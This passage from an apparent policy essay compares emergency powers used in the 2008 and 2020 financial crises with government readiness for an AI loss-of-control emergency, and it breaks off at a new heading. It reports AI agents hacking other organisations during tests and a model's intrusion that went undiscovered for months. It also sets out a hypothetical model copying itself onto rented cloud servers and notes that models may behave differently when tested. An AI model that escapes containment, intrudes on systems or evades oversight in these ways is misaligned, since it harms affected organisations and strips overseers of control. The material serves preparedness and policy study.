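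The difference between the public and private versions can matter near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

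Anthropic redacted the details on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but a weak reason not to show them to a government. Bank examiners in 2009 also saw confidential records, but they had a legal right to them, and the banks could not edit the results. METR depends on the company's consent, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

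### Whether a report would arrive in time

Governments mostly rely on developers to tell them when something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

| Place | Deadline for the first report | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
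| EU (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | learns that its model was involved |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred |

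In every case the deadline starts running only when the developer learns of the incident, and Anthropic didn't find the January intrusion by one of its models until August. If discovery takes 200 days, shortening the deadline from 15 days to one moves the report from day 215 to day 201. Better monitoring would save far more time than a stricter deadline.

Legal definitions can delay a report further. California counts the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. (A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.) A stolen model could therefore be in use for weeks before this part of the law required anyone to report it.

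Even prompt discovery might not be enough. A one-terabyte model file would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A developer that took the full five days the European code allows for reporting would file its report long after the copying had finished. In a slower emergency, such as a series of attempted cyberattacks over several months, the same report could still help officials warn the next victims.

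A developer can always call sooner, and many probably would, but a phone call would not give officials a list of the data centres, copies and dependent services. Someone has to compile that list before the emergency. A rule that demanded a full account within an hour would produce many bad accounts. California comes closest to requiring such information regularly. Large developers there must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries do not show where a model is running. A full register would, but it would also help anyone who wanted to steal a model, so a government would have to protect it as carefully as the models themselves.

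## Prepared powers and improvised ones, from 2008 to the reuse of 2020

Officials who know which firms are in trouble still need a legal power to help them, because a US government agency may do only what a law permits. In 2008 the Federal Reserve already had a broad power to lend. The Treasury had a plan for strengthening banks but no power to carry it out. When investors fled money market funds that September, the Treasury had neither a plan nor a power designed for the problem, so it used a power from a 1934 law about the dollar.

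| Measure in 2008 | Readiness beforehand | Decision | In operation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to Bear Stearns | Power already in law | Fed vote, 14 March | 14 March | 0 |
| Guarantee of money market funds | No plan, and a power meant for something else | Announcement, 19 September | 29 September | 10 |
| Purchase of bank shares | Plan since April, no power | Request to Congress, 18 September | 28 October | 40 |

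Nobody had planned the guarantee, yet it took a quarter as long as the share purchases because the Treasury already controlled the money behind it. The comparison is rough, since buying shares in banks is a bigger job than insuring funds. But a plan saves less time if officials still have to ask a legislature for the power to carry it out.

### A lending power from 1932

Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in July 1932, during the Great Depression. The clause allows the Fed to lend beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Within five days, the Fed authorised its regional Reserve Banks to use it, but they lent little. Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, counts 123 loans over the next four years, worth $1.5 million in total, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter maker. The Fed did not lend under the clause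 again until 2008.

In 2008, Section 13(3) let the Fed lend to almost anyone, on three conditions. At least five of the Fed's seven governors had to approve. The borrower had to be unable to get enough credit from other banks. The loan had to be endorsed or secured "to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank making it, meaning that a third party guaranteed repayment or the borrower put up collateral. The original clause had limited the Fed to debts that arose from farming, industry or commerce, which ruled out securities firms. Congress removed that limit in 1991, in response to the 1987 stock market crash. Without that change, the Fed would have struggled to lend to investment banks in 2008.

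The voting rule nearly caused trouble at the first attempt, according to *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018) by Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, who were the chief lawyers of the Fed's board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis. On Friday 14 March 2008 Bear Stearns needed cash to get through the day. The board had two vacancies, and one governor was travelling and out of reach, which left four votes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, Congress had passed a provision that let the available governors act alone if they were unanimous and the need was immediate, and the four voted 4–0.

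The rule on security mattered more six months later, when Lehman Brothers was failing. Barclays, a British bank, was interested in buying Lehman but could not guarantee its trades until Barclays shareholders voted. Until then, the Fed would have had to guarantee them without limit. Firms that examined Lehman's accounts that weekend reported finding large losses. Alvarez and colleagues argue that a loan the lender does not expect to get back is partly a gift, which Section 13(3) does not allow.

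They are defending their own advice, and the clause let the Reserve Bank decide how much security was enough. Swagel accepts that the Fed could in principle have lent against whatever assets Lehman had not already pledged, much as it did with AIG. He thinks this would not have saved the firm but might have given time for a more orderly closure. So both the law and its own estimate of Lehman's assets constrained the Fed.

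In October 2008 the Fed's lawyers read the same rule more inventively. Companies were struggling to sell commercial paper, the short-term IOUs, often issued without collateral, that many of them use to cover running costs. The lawyers reasoned that an endorsement is effectively a kind of insurance. The Fed therefore charged every company that used its new programme a fee, added a premium for paper without collateral, and counted the pooled fees as security for its lending. The programme opened 20 days after the Fed announced it.

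Some of these readings carried legal risk. As a condition of its loan to AIG, the Fed demanded shares amounting to nearly 80 percent of the company. Alvarez and colleagues call this a normal term for lending to a troubled borrower. In 2015 a trial judge held that the Fed had no right to the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court threw the case out in 2017 because the shareholder who sued was not entitled to bring it, without deciding whether the Fed had acted lawfully.

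### The "Break the Glass" memo

In early 2008 the US Treasury could not put capital into any financial firm, although governments in Britain, France and Switzerland could. That February Paulson asked his staff to work out options with the Fed. Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote them up in a memo that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. In April Paulson took both men to the Fed to show Bernanke the memo, as Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts.

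The memo dealt with a banking system that had too little capital to bear its losses on mortgage securities, which one estimate put at $250 billion. It gave four options:

- buy the bad mortgage assets from the banks;
- insure those assets against further losses;
- buy shares in the banks;
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer homeowners would default and the securities built on their mortgages would recover.

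The proposed fund was $500 billion. This was expected to roughly offset the losses if the Treasury bought a mix of assets and shares and banks raised some money themselves.

The Treasury did not ask Congress for the fund, partly because it feared that a refusal would start a panic. Swagel adds that the economy was still growing in April and the government was only just sending out tax rebates to support it, so legislators saw no emergency. He also could not imagine Congress creating such a fund and leaving it unspent. That is a problem for any break-the-glass plan, which depends on money or powers that officials leave alone until they need them.

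Paulson preferred to buy assets. He disliked anything that resembled nationalisation, and he hoped the announcement of a large buyer alone would raise the price of mortgage securities and repair the banks' accounts. He also thought talk of government ownership would frighten investors, who had just seen the government take rights to about 80 percent of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG. Swagel believes Congress would have rejected a bill to buy stakes in banks anyway, because House Republicans would have refused to vote for it and Democrats would not have passed something so unpopular without them.

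The request of 18 September therefore covered only mortgage-related assets. The final Act, which passed on 3 October after the House had voted down an earlier version, also let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" if the Secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. That included bank shares, so the Treasury did not have to go back to Congress when it decided a few days later to buy those instead.

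### Why the Treasury bought shares instead of mortgages

Six months after the memo, its preferred option of buying mortgage assets was still only an idea, and the Treasury could not have carried it out quickly. It needed auctions to set prices for more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans. Jester and colleagues recall advice that even test auctions would probably have to wait until December. Those tests would have covered a few hundred million dollars of assets, while banks held an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets.

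Buying assets also did less per dollar. Banks lend mostly borrowed money, but regulators and creditors expect a bank's own capital to cover some share of what it owns. If that share is 10 percent, a bank with $10 billion of capital can own at most $100 billion of loans and securities. Suppose a bank is already at that limit and the government has $1 billion to spend on it.

| What the government buys for $1 billion | Bank's capital afterwards | Most it can own | Room for new loans |
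|---|---|---|---|
| Securities the bank values at $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Securities the bank values at $0.8 billion | $10.2 billion | $102 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Securities the bank values at $1.25 billion | $9.75 billion | $97.5 billion | none; it must shrink by $1.25 billion |
| New shares in the bank | $11 billion | $110 billion | $10 billion |

In the first case the bank has only swapped securities for cash, which it can lend once. New shares add to its capital, and with a 10 percent capital requirement each dollar of capital supports $10 of loans (1 ÷ 0.10). A 12 percent requirement gives about $8 and an 8 percent requirement gives about $12, which roughly matches the range Jester and colleagues quote.

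As the middle rows show, buying assets adds capital only if the government overpays, which is a hidden gift to the bank's owners. If the auctions produced low prices, banks would have to admit losses not yet in their accounts. Buying shares avoided this problem, but it only gave banks room to lend. To use all of that room, the bank in the example would have to borrow another $9 billion, and in October 2008 few investors were lending to banks. The government therefore paired the share purchases with an FDIC guarantee of new bank debt.

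Staff at the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC designed the programme in the ten days after the Act passed. The law did not let them force a bank to take part, and they wanted healthy banks to join so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. They made the terms attractive:

- The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote, so bankers did not have to fear government control.
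- Each bank could sell the Treasury shares worth between 1 and 3 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, up to $25 billion.
- The dividend was 5 percent for five years, less than private investors would have charged, and 9 percent after that, which gave banks a reason to repay.
- Banks could go on paying dividends to their other shareholders but could not raise them.

The decision to let banks keep paying dividends drew heavy criticism, because a bank that needs public capital can conserve some of its own by not paying them. Jester and colleagues reply that a ban would have kept many banks out of the program. Many investors also doubted that preferred shares would absorb losses as well as ordinary shares. An earlier draft of the program would have matched whatever capital a bank raised privately, but the team dropped that idea because even the strongest banks could hardly sell shares at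 the time.

The memo helped mainly by familiarizing the people who had to choose in October with the option of buying shares. It had not prepared anyone to carry out the option its readers liked best. The broad wording of the Act probably saved more time than the memo did.

### A currency fund used to guarantee savings

No memo had laid out the money market guarantee in advance. The Treasury backed it with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar. By 2008 the fund held about $50 billion, which the Treasury could use without further approval. The Treasury had drawn on it in 1995 to help Mexico when Congress would not. McNamara (2016), in *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, reports that in September 2008 officials saw the fund as the only tool they had.

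To use it, they had to connect savers' accounts to the exchange rate. They reasoned that the run would force funds to sell assets cheaply, which would damage the economy and in turn weaken the dollar. Alvarez and colleagues consider this well within the Secretary's discretion. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which examined the rescues for Congress, was less sure. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*, the panel noted that the Treasury had published no legal analysis and that the same reasoning could justify many other domestic uses.

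The first design also contained a serious mistake, because it covered any money in a fund when the fund got into trouble, including money that arrived after the announcement. Bank deposits above the insurance limit had no such protection, so large depositors would have had good reason to move their money into money market funds, which could have started a run on the banks. The FDIC insisted on a cut-off, and the guarantee then covered only shares that investors already held on 19 September.

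Many fund managers did not want the guarantee. Strong funds saw no need to pay for it, and others worried that it would make them look weak or lead to permanent regulation. The Treasury wanted nearly all funds to join, so it promised to end the programme within a year and charged 4 to 6 cents a year for every $100 covered. The industry was earning about 10 cents on the same amount. Funds with 93 percent of the industry's assets joined.

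A fund had to close before it could claim on the Treasury's guarantee. If a $100 million fund sold its assets for $90 million, its investors would share that and the Treasury would add the missing $10 million. Officials called this "death insurance". These terms gave the funds' parent companies a strong reason to cover losses themselves. As many as a third of the 100 largest funds lost enough value to be at risk of falling below $1 a share, but in every case the parent company made up the difference. The Treasury had insured $3.2 trillion with $50 billion, or less than 2 cents for each dollar. It paid no claims and collected $1.2 billion in fees.

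The Congressional Research Service's *Money Market Mutual Funds* notes that the Treasury had not sought specific authorisation from Congress before announcing the guarantee. In October 2008 Congress let the programme continue but prohibited the Treasury from using the fund in this way again.

### Reusing the 2008 programmes in March 2020

When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, investors again pulled cash out of money market funds and companies again struggled to sell commercial paper. This time the Fed had old programmes to copy, but it had less freedom because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had limited Section 13(3) to programmes open to many borrowers and approved by the Treasury Secretary. The Act had also barred the FDIC from guaranteeing bank debt again without Congress's consent.

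| Programme | 2008: announced, opened | Days | 2020: announced, opened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returned in 2020** | | | | |
| Loans to securities dealers | 16 March, 17 March | 1 | 17 March, 20 March | 3 |
| Loans to buy assets from money market funds | 19 September, 22 September | 3 | 18 March, 23 March | 5 |
| Commercial paper | 7 October, 27 October | 20 | 17 March, 14 April | 28 |
| Loans against bundles of consumer and business debt | 25 November, 17 March 2009 | 112 | 23 March, 17 June | 86 |
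| **Did not return** | | | | |
| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | 19 September, 29 September | 10 | | |
| **New in 2020** | | | | |
| Loans to banks against government-guaranteed small business loans | | | 9 April, 16 April | 7 |
| Loans to states and cities | | | 9 April, 26 May | 47 |
| Purchases of existing corporate bonds and bond funds | | | 23 March, 12 May | 50 |
| Loans to mid-sized companies (Main Street) | | | 9 April, 6 July | 88 |
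| Purchases of new corporate bonds | | | 23 March, 29 June | 98 |
| **For comparison: European Central Bank** | | | | |
| Pandemic bond purchases | | | 18 March, 26 March | 8 |

Three of the four programmes that returned in 2020 took longer to open after they were announced than they had the first time. Experience mainly shortened the time before the announcement. In 2008 the Fed announced its commercial paper programme 22 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the programme for bundled debt 71 days after it. In 2020 it announced all four within 12 days of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. Officials did not have to invent the programmes again or persuade each other that they were legal. But they still had to draw up contracts, hire outside managers and revise the terms, which took about as long as before.

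Existing programmes helped the Treasury improve on some of the improvisations of 2008. In 2020 it put $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund behind each of several Fed programmes to absorb the first losses. For commercial paper, this gave the Fed firmer security than the pool of fees used in 2008. On 27 March Congress provided up to $454 billion more to support the Fed's lending. The same law temporarily lifted the ban on guaranteeing money market funds, but the Treasury did not bring the guarantee back, as the New Bagehot Project notes.

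The new programmes were mostly slower, and some reached few borrowers. The Main Street programme could support $600 billion of loans but produced about $17.5 billion. Banks had to arrange each loan and keep 5 percent of it, and many companies found the terms unsuitable. The programme for states and cities could lend $500 billion but lent less than $7 billion, to Illinois and New York's transport authority. Low use does not always mean failure, since investors had begun buying state and city bonds again before the programme opened. That explanation applies less well to Main Street, because most mid-sized companies cannot sell bonds.

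Corporate bonds offer the best comparison between a prepared central bank and an unprepared one. The European Central Bank (ECB) had been buying them since 2016. On 18 March 2020 it announced a €750 billion programme to buy government and private debt, and it began buying eight days later with the staff, dealers and procedures it already had. Its governing council also loosened some of its own rules, for example by admitting Greek government bonds. The Fed had no power to buy corporate bonds outright. It had to set up a separate company, lend to it under Section 13(3) and obtain Treasury money to absorb losses, and the first purchase came 50 days after the Fed announced its programme.

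The Fed was as quick as the ECB where it could use an everyday power. It routinely trades US government bonds, and when that market stopped working properly in March 2020, it bought roughly $1 trillion of them in about a month.

### The dispute over standing powers

Former officials have generally wanted broader legal powers in place before the next crisis. The Group of Thirty's *Managing the Next Financial Crisis* (2018) found that reforms since 2008 had made the failure of a single firm easier to handle but had left governments less flexible in a crisis of the whole system, above all in the United States. Geithner co-chaired the panel of former central bankers and finance officials that produced it. Alvarez and colleagues would give agencies a wide range of emergency powers, with strict rules on when and how far to use them. March 2020 weakened the case for broader powers somewhat, since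 the Fed managed with the powers it still had and Congress added money within weeks. But no giant financial firm was about to fail that month, so officials did not need the powers that Congress had removed.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that in 2008 the Fed needed to buy assets and take ownership stakes but had authority only to lend, so it structured purchases as loans. It did this, for example, through the company it set up to hold $30 billion of Bear Stearns assets. On this view, when the law is too narrow, officials stretch it to carry out rescues anyway, which makes the rescues slower and leaves them open to challenge. Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, cites a related argument by Posner and Anthony Casey that rescues are useful because Congress cannot foresee every contingency and insure against it in advance.

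Judge proposes an Emergency Guarantee Authority that would let the Treasury Secretary guarantee almost any kind of short-term claim during a panic, inside or outside the banking system. She chooses guarantees because they can stop a run whatever caused it, whereas a loan from the central bank does not reassure creditors who suspect the borrower is insolvent. A guarantee also gives officials time to find out what is wrong and decide who should bear the losses.

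The authority and every guarantee issued under it would expire two years after the Secretary first used the authority, and the Secretary could not protect the same claims again. Judge wants the deadline because governments that have stopped a panic tend to put off dealing with the bad debts behind it. She would also have the Secretary let the first large firm fail (in 2008, this would have been Bear Stearns) before protecting the others, so that firms could not count on a rescue.

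Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2019), in *FEMA for Finance*, support the idea for threats from outside finance, such as war or a cyberattack that disables the payments system. Bankers do not cause these events by lending recklessly, so a promise of help should do little to encourage them. For crises that start inside the financial system they see several dangers:

- **Copying each other's risks.** In late 2007 the largest banks and investment firms all had capital of only about 2 to 4 percent of their assets. If every big firm is equally weak, no Secretary will dare to let the first one fail.
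- **Getting round the deadline.** A firm could give a guaranteed product a new name, or Congress could extend the law. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under government control more than ten years after their rescue.
- **Weaker rules in good times.** Legislators might ease expensive capital requirements if they thought the guarantee would cover any trouble.

They also object to keeping insolvent firms open. Suppose a firm has $80 billion of assets and owes $50 billion to short-term creditors and $50 billion to long-term ones. If it closed today and its creditors shared equally, each would get 80 cents on the dollar. If the government instead lends it $50 billion against its assets, the short-term creditors can withdraw all their money. When the firm finally closes, the government collects its $50 billion first, and the long-term creditors share the remaining $30 billion, or 60 cents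 on the dollar.

The main reply to the moral hazard objection is that governments rescue the system anyway. Judge argues that no government can credibly promise not to, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz agree. If investors already expect a rescue, a law that provides for one may add little to the temptation to take risks, and it can attach conditions that an improvised rescue might lack. The "death insurance" of 2008 shows how such a condition can work. Another idea is a standing $1 trillion fund, which the government could use only if the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC all agreed. Large financial firms would pay for part of this insurance in advance.

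Evidence on how the 2008 guarantee affected behaviour is thin. *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (Strahan and Tanyeri, 2015) looked at 27 money market funds that had to sell assets because so many investors left after Lehman failed. The funds sold their safest holdings first, which left them with riskier ones, but over the next quarter they cut their risk more than other funds did. So the guarantee does not seem to have made them reckless. A quarter is a short time, though, and Congress had just ruled out a second guarantee. In March 2020 investors ran from the riskier money market funds again, and the Fed stepped in again.

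Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would deal with most of these problems by setting stricter conditions, so that the Secretary could not use the authority for trouble that financial firms had caused themselves. It may be hard to distinguish such trouble from an outside threat in time to act. The shock of March 2020 came from a virus, but it did so much damage to the government bond market partly because hedge funds had bought bonds with borrowed money and had to sell them quickly. The Secretary would have had only a few days to decide whether that counted as an outside threat.

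## Legal powers and response plans for an AI emergency

The European Union has legal powers over AI models, but it designed them mainly to enforce rules in ordinary times. The United States and Britain would have to rely on emergency laws that predate modern AI. China has wide emergency powers and has added AI to its national emergency plan, but its detailed guidance is mostly for companies.

If an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, the quickest remedy may need no special law, because a cloud company can usually cut off a customer under its own terms of service. Legal powers matter if the company doubts the warning it receives, fears a lawsuit or is in another country.

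| Instrument | Type | Use against the escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Power | Inspect the model and keep it off the market, but not order a cloud company to act |
| Older US emergency laws | Powers meant for other purposes | Uncertain; strongest if the threat comes from abroad |
| US National Cyber Incident Response Plan | Plan | Settle which agency does what |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Promise | Developers might notice the copying sooner |
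| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Power for any serious emergency | Order servers in Britain to shut down |
| Britain's National Capabilities Assessment | Plan | None yet, because it has no AI scenarios |
| China's emergency plan and laws | Plan backed by powers | Restrict network communications in a region |

### What the European Commission can order

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the Commission can take, in order of severity: demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

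*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives inspectors a legal right to more access than METR had at Anthropic. They can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's employees can see. They can also require logging to be switched off so that the developer cannot watch them work.

The same regulation contains the nearest thing to an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no waiting period for such an order, but the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its findings before imposing a fine.

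An interim order requires an apparent breach of the rules, whereas the Federal Reserve's power under Section 13(3) depends on how bad the circumstances are. If a developer followed every rule and still lost control of a model, the Commission could fall back on AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which lets it ask a developer to restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". But it can demand safeguards against a wider risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and it must consult a board of member states before starting that evaluation.

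All of these powers apply to the company that provides the model, so copies of a model could keep running on rented servers even after the Commission banned its sale.

The Commission's authority is also least certain over unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research, and the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organisations in 2026 escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers contest this. The US Treasury stretched the law at least as far in 2008 when it used a currency fund to guarantee savings, but it took only a few days.

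OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and the Commission sent its requests for information in October, when it still had to ask the companies whether their agents had hit any organisation in the EU. The decision on formal proceedings could slip to January 2027. The breaches were already over, so this timeline is a poor guide to how fast the Commission would move against a continuing danger. The Commission may also lack the staff to move fast. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the most capable models small, and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

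### Stretching older American laws

Congress has passed no law for AI emergencies. The administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that it left open which legal authorities agencies would use. Officials would probably start with these statutes:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come largely from abroad, so the Act suits a stolen model in foreign hands better than an American model on American servers.
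- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. This could secure computing capacity or engineers for the response. An order to stop work would be a much bolder use of it.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers have long disputed how far this covers the internet.

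The third of these laws is as old as the fund behind the money market guarantee, but stretching its meaning would be harder. In 2008, the government mostly used creative legal readings to give firms money they wanted, so few people had a reason to sue. AIG's shareholders, who lost most of their company, were an exception. An AI developer or cloud company that received a shutdown order would lose business at once and might sue the same day.

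An ordinary search warrant may be more useful. In April 2021 a federal court let the FBI, without first asking the owners, delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of private computers that ran Microsoft's Exchange email software. The warrant came more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaw the hackers had used, and the FBI knew exactly which files to remove. An AI system that kept moving between computers would be harder to remove.

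For a cyberattack, the government also has the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. According to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a December 2024 draft update describes how a coordination group would run the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help the victims, and intelligence officials would gather information.

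The draft includes a severity scale from zero to five. Level zero ("white") is an unconfirmed or insignificant incident. Level three ("orange") is one that officials expect to measurably affect, for example, public safety or the economy. Level five ("black") is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

This would work well enough for an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. It would work less well for the escaped model, because the scale rates an incident by its expected consequences. A model that was quietly copying itself might stay at level one or two until it did damage, and by then there could be far more copies to find. The plan also divides work among agencies without giving any of them new legal powers.

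### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord is voluntary, and Duball describes the policy as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

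The accord itself contained no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check compliance |

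The monitoring teams could be valuable, since Anthropic took months to discover an intrusion by one of its own models. The audits are harder to judge because the companies have set no date for finishing them. None of the five promises commits a company to stop anything in an emergency or lets the government force it to. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although they run the two largest cloud services, where an escaped model might well end up.

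### Britain and China

Britain may have the broadest usable emergency power of any Western country. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating or destroying property. Ministers can make them only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow.

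On paper, ministers could order servers in Britain to shut down within hours, but this power would not extend to servers in Virginia. It is also untested, since the government did not use it even for COVID-19.

Britain's plans for an AI emergency are much weaker than its legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the national risk assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely. It also treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden crisis. The National Capabilities Assessment tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026, but nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

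Chinese planners have dealt with AI more directly. The national plan of February 2025 calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a national standards committee followed this in September 2025 with guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also apply the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

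Chinese authorities have legal powers to back up these documents. Developers must register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, so officials know that those models exist. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve limits on network communications in a region during a major security incident. But the paper argues that preparation for catastrophic AI risks is underdeveloped because existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security. Officials also learn little from registration about models that companies use only internally.

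### RAND on detection, escalation and containment

Even a government with enough power would need to know when and how to use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined this for RAND, a US research institute, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, and outsiders check little of either. Models may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers don't even share a practical understanding of what "loss of control" means, although the term already appears in California's law and the EU's code of practice.

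Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for escalating an AI incident to an emergency, and developers' safety frameworks differ. In a bank run, officials can at least see money leaving, but an official who learns that a model has copied itself once has no agreed basis for deciding whether to call a minister.

They warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough. If an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, containment may fail altogether. Their recommendations include a shared definition with criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, regular training in escalation, and containment measures that developers can apply quickly.

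Some of this has happened since. For example, the EU and California now require developers to report serious incidents. The recommendations on containment leave the measures to developers and researchers, while governments mainly improve security and safety practices. That is sensible while the model is on the developer's own computers, but once it has left them, the developer has no more right than anyone else to shut down the machines it is running on.

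### A pilot test of what governments would need

Mengesha and colleagues ask which government capabilities would be useful across many crises, rather than predicting which AI crisis is most likely. Britain's experience shows the appeal of this approach. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans for influenza did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

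They first built a grid of scenarios. For each of four kinds of crisis, they chose three features, each with two possible values.

| Kind of crisis | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether the AI is in a few places or many; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority; whether a person approves the key action |
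| Biological attack | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority; whether access is narrow or wide |
| Cyberattack | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether access is narrow or wide; whether a person approves the key action |

Three two-way features give eight combinations for each of the four kinds, or 32 possible scenarios. The pilot's library held 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers). The grid is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. Of the 15 scenarios US emergency planners adopted in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism.

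The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing resources". Raters take a capability and a scenario and ask three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could replace it?

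They also score how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would do to others, each from 1 to 3. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, for instance, a capability counts in every scenario where it applies, helps at least moderately and does less than severe harm. Suppose cutting off a widely used model scores 3 for help and 2 for harm. It would count under this rule but not under a stricter one that accepts only harm scores of 1.

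The most striking result concerns loss of control. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were necessary, while biological scenarios needed only a few. Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of having each capability ready, and the chances are independent. The chance that it has everything it needs is then:

- 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent if it needs 3 capabilities;
- 0.9¹² ≈ 28 percent if it needs 12.

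Raising each chance to 95 percent would give only about a 54 percent chance of all 12. The odds would probably be better than that, because a well-run government would tend to be good at many of them together. In 2008 a single guarantee that nobody had planned stopped the run on money market funds. If the pilot is even roughly right, no single tool could do the same after a loss of control.

The team also compared what each scenario required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but only 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

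Mengesha and colleagues warn that the numbers are illustrative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities and assigned the scores themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Where no government has ever tried something, a rating is an informed guess. The result of 12 out of 13 could change considerably if other people did the rating or if the remaining 52 capabilities were included. Even so, the method is useful for finding tasks that no institution is responsible for. Governments could also follow two of the paper's suggestions at little cost, by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking whether their contacts with developers, cloud companies and allies would work in an emergency.

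### The case against broad standing powers

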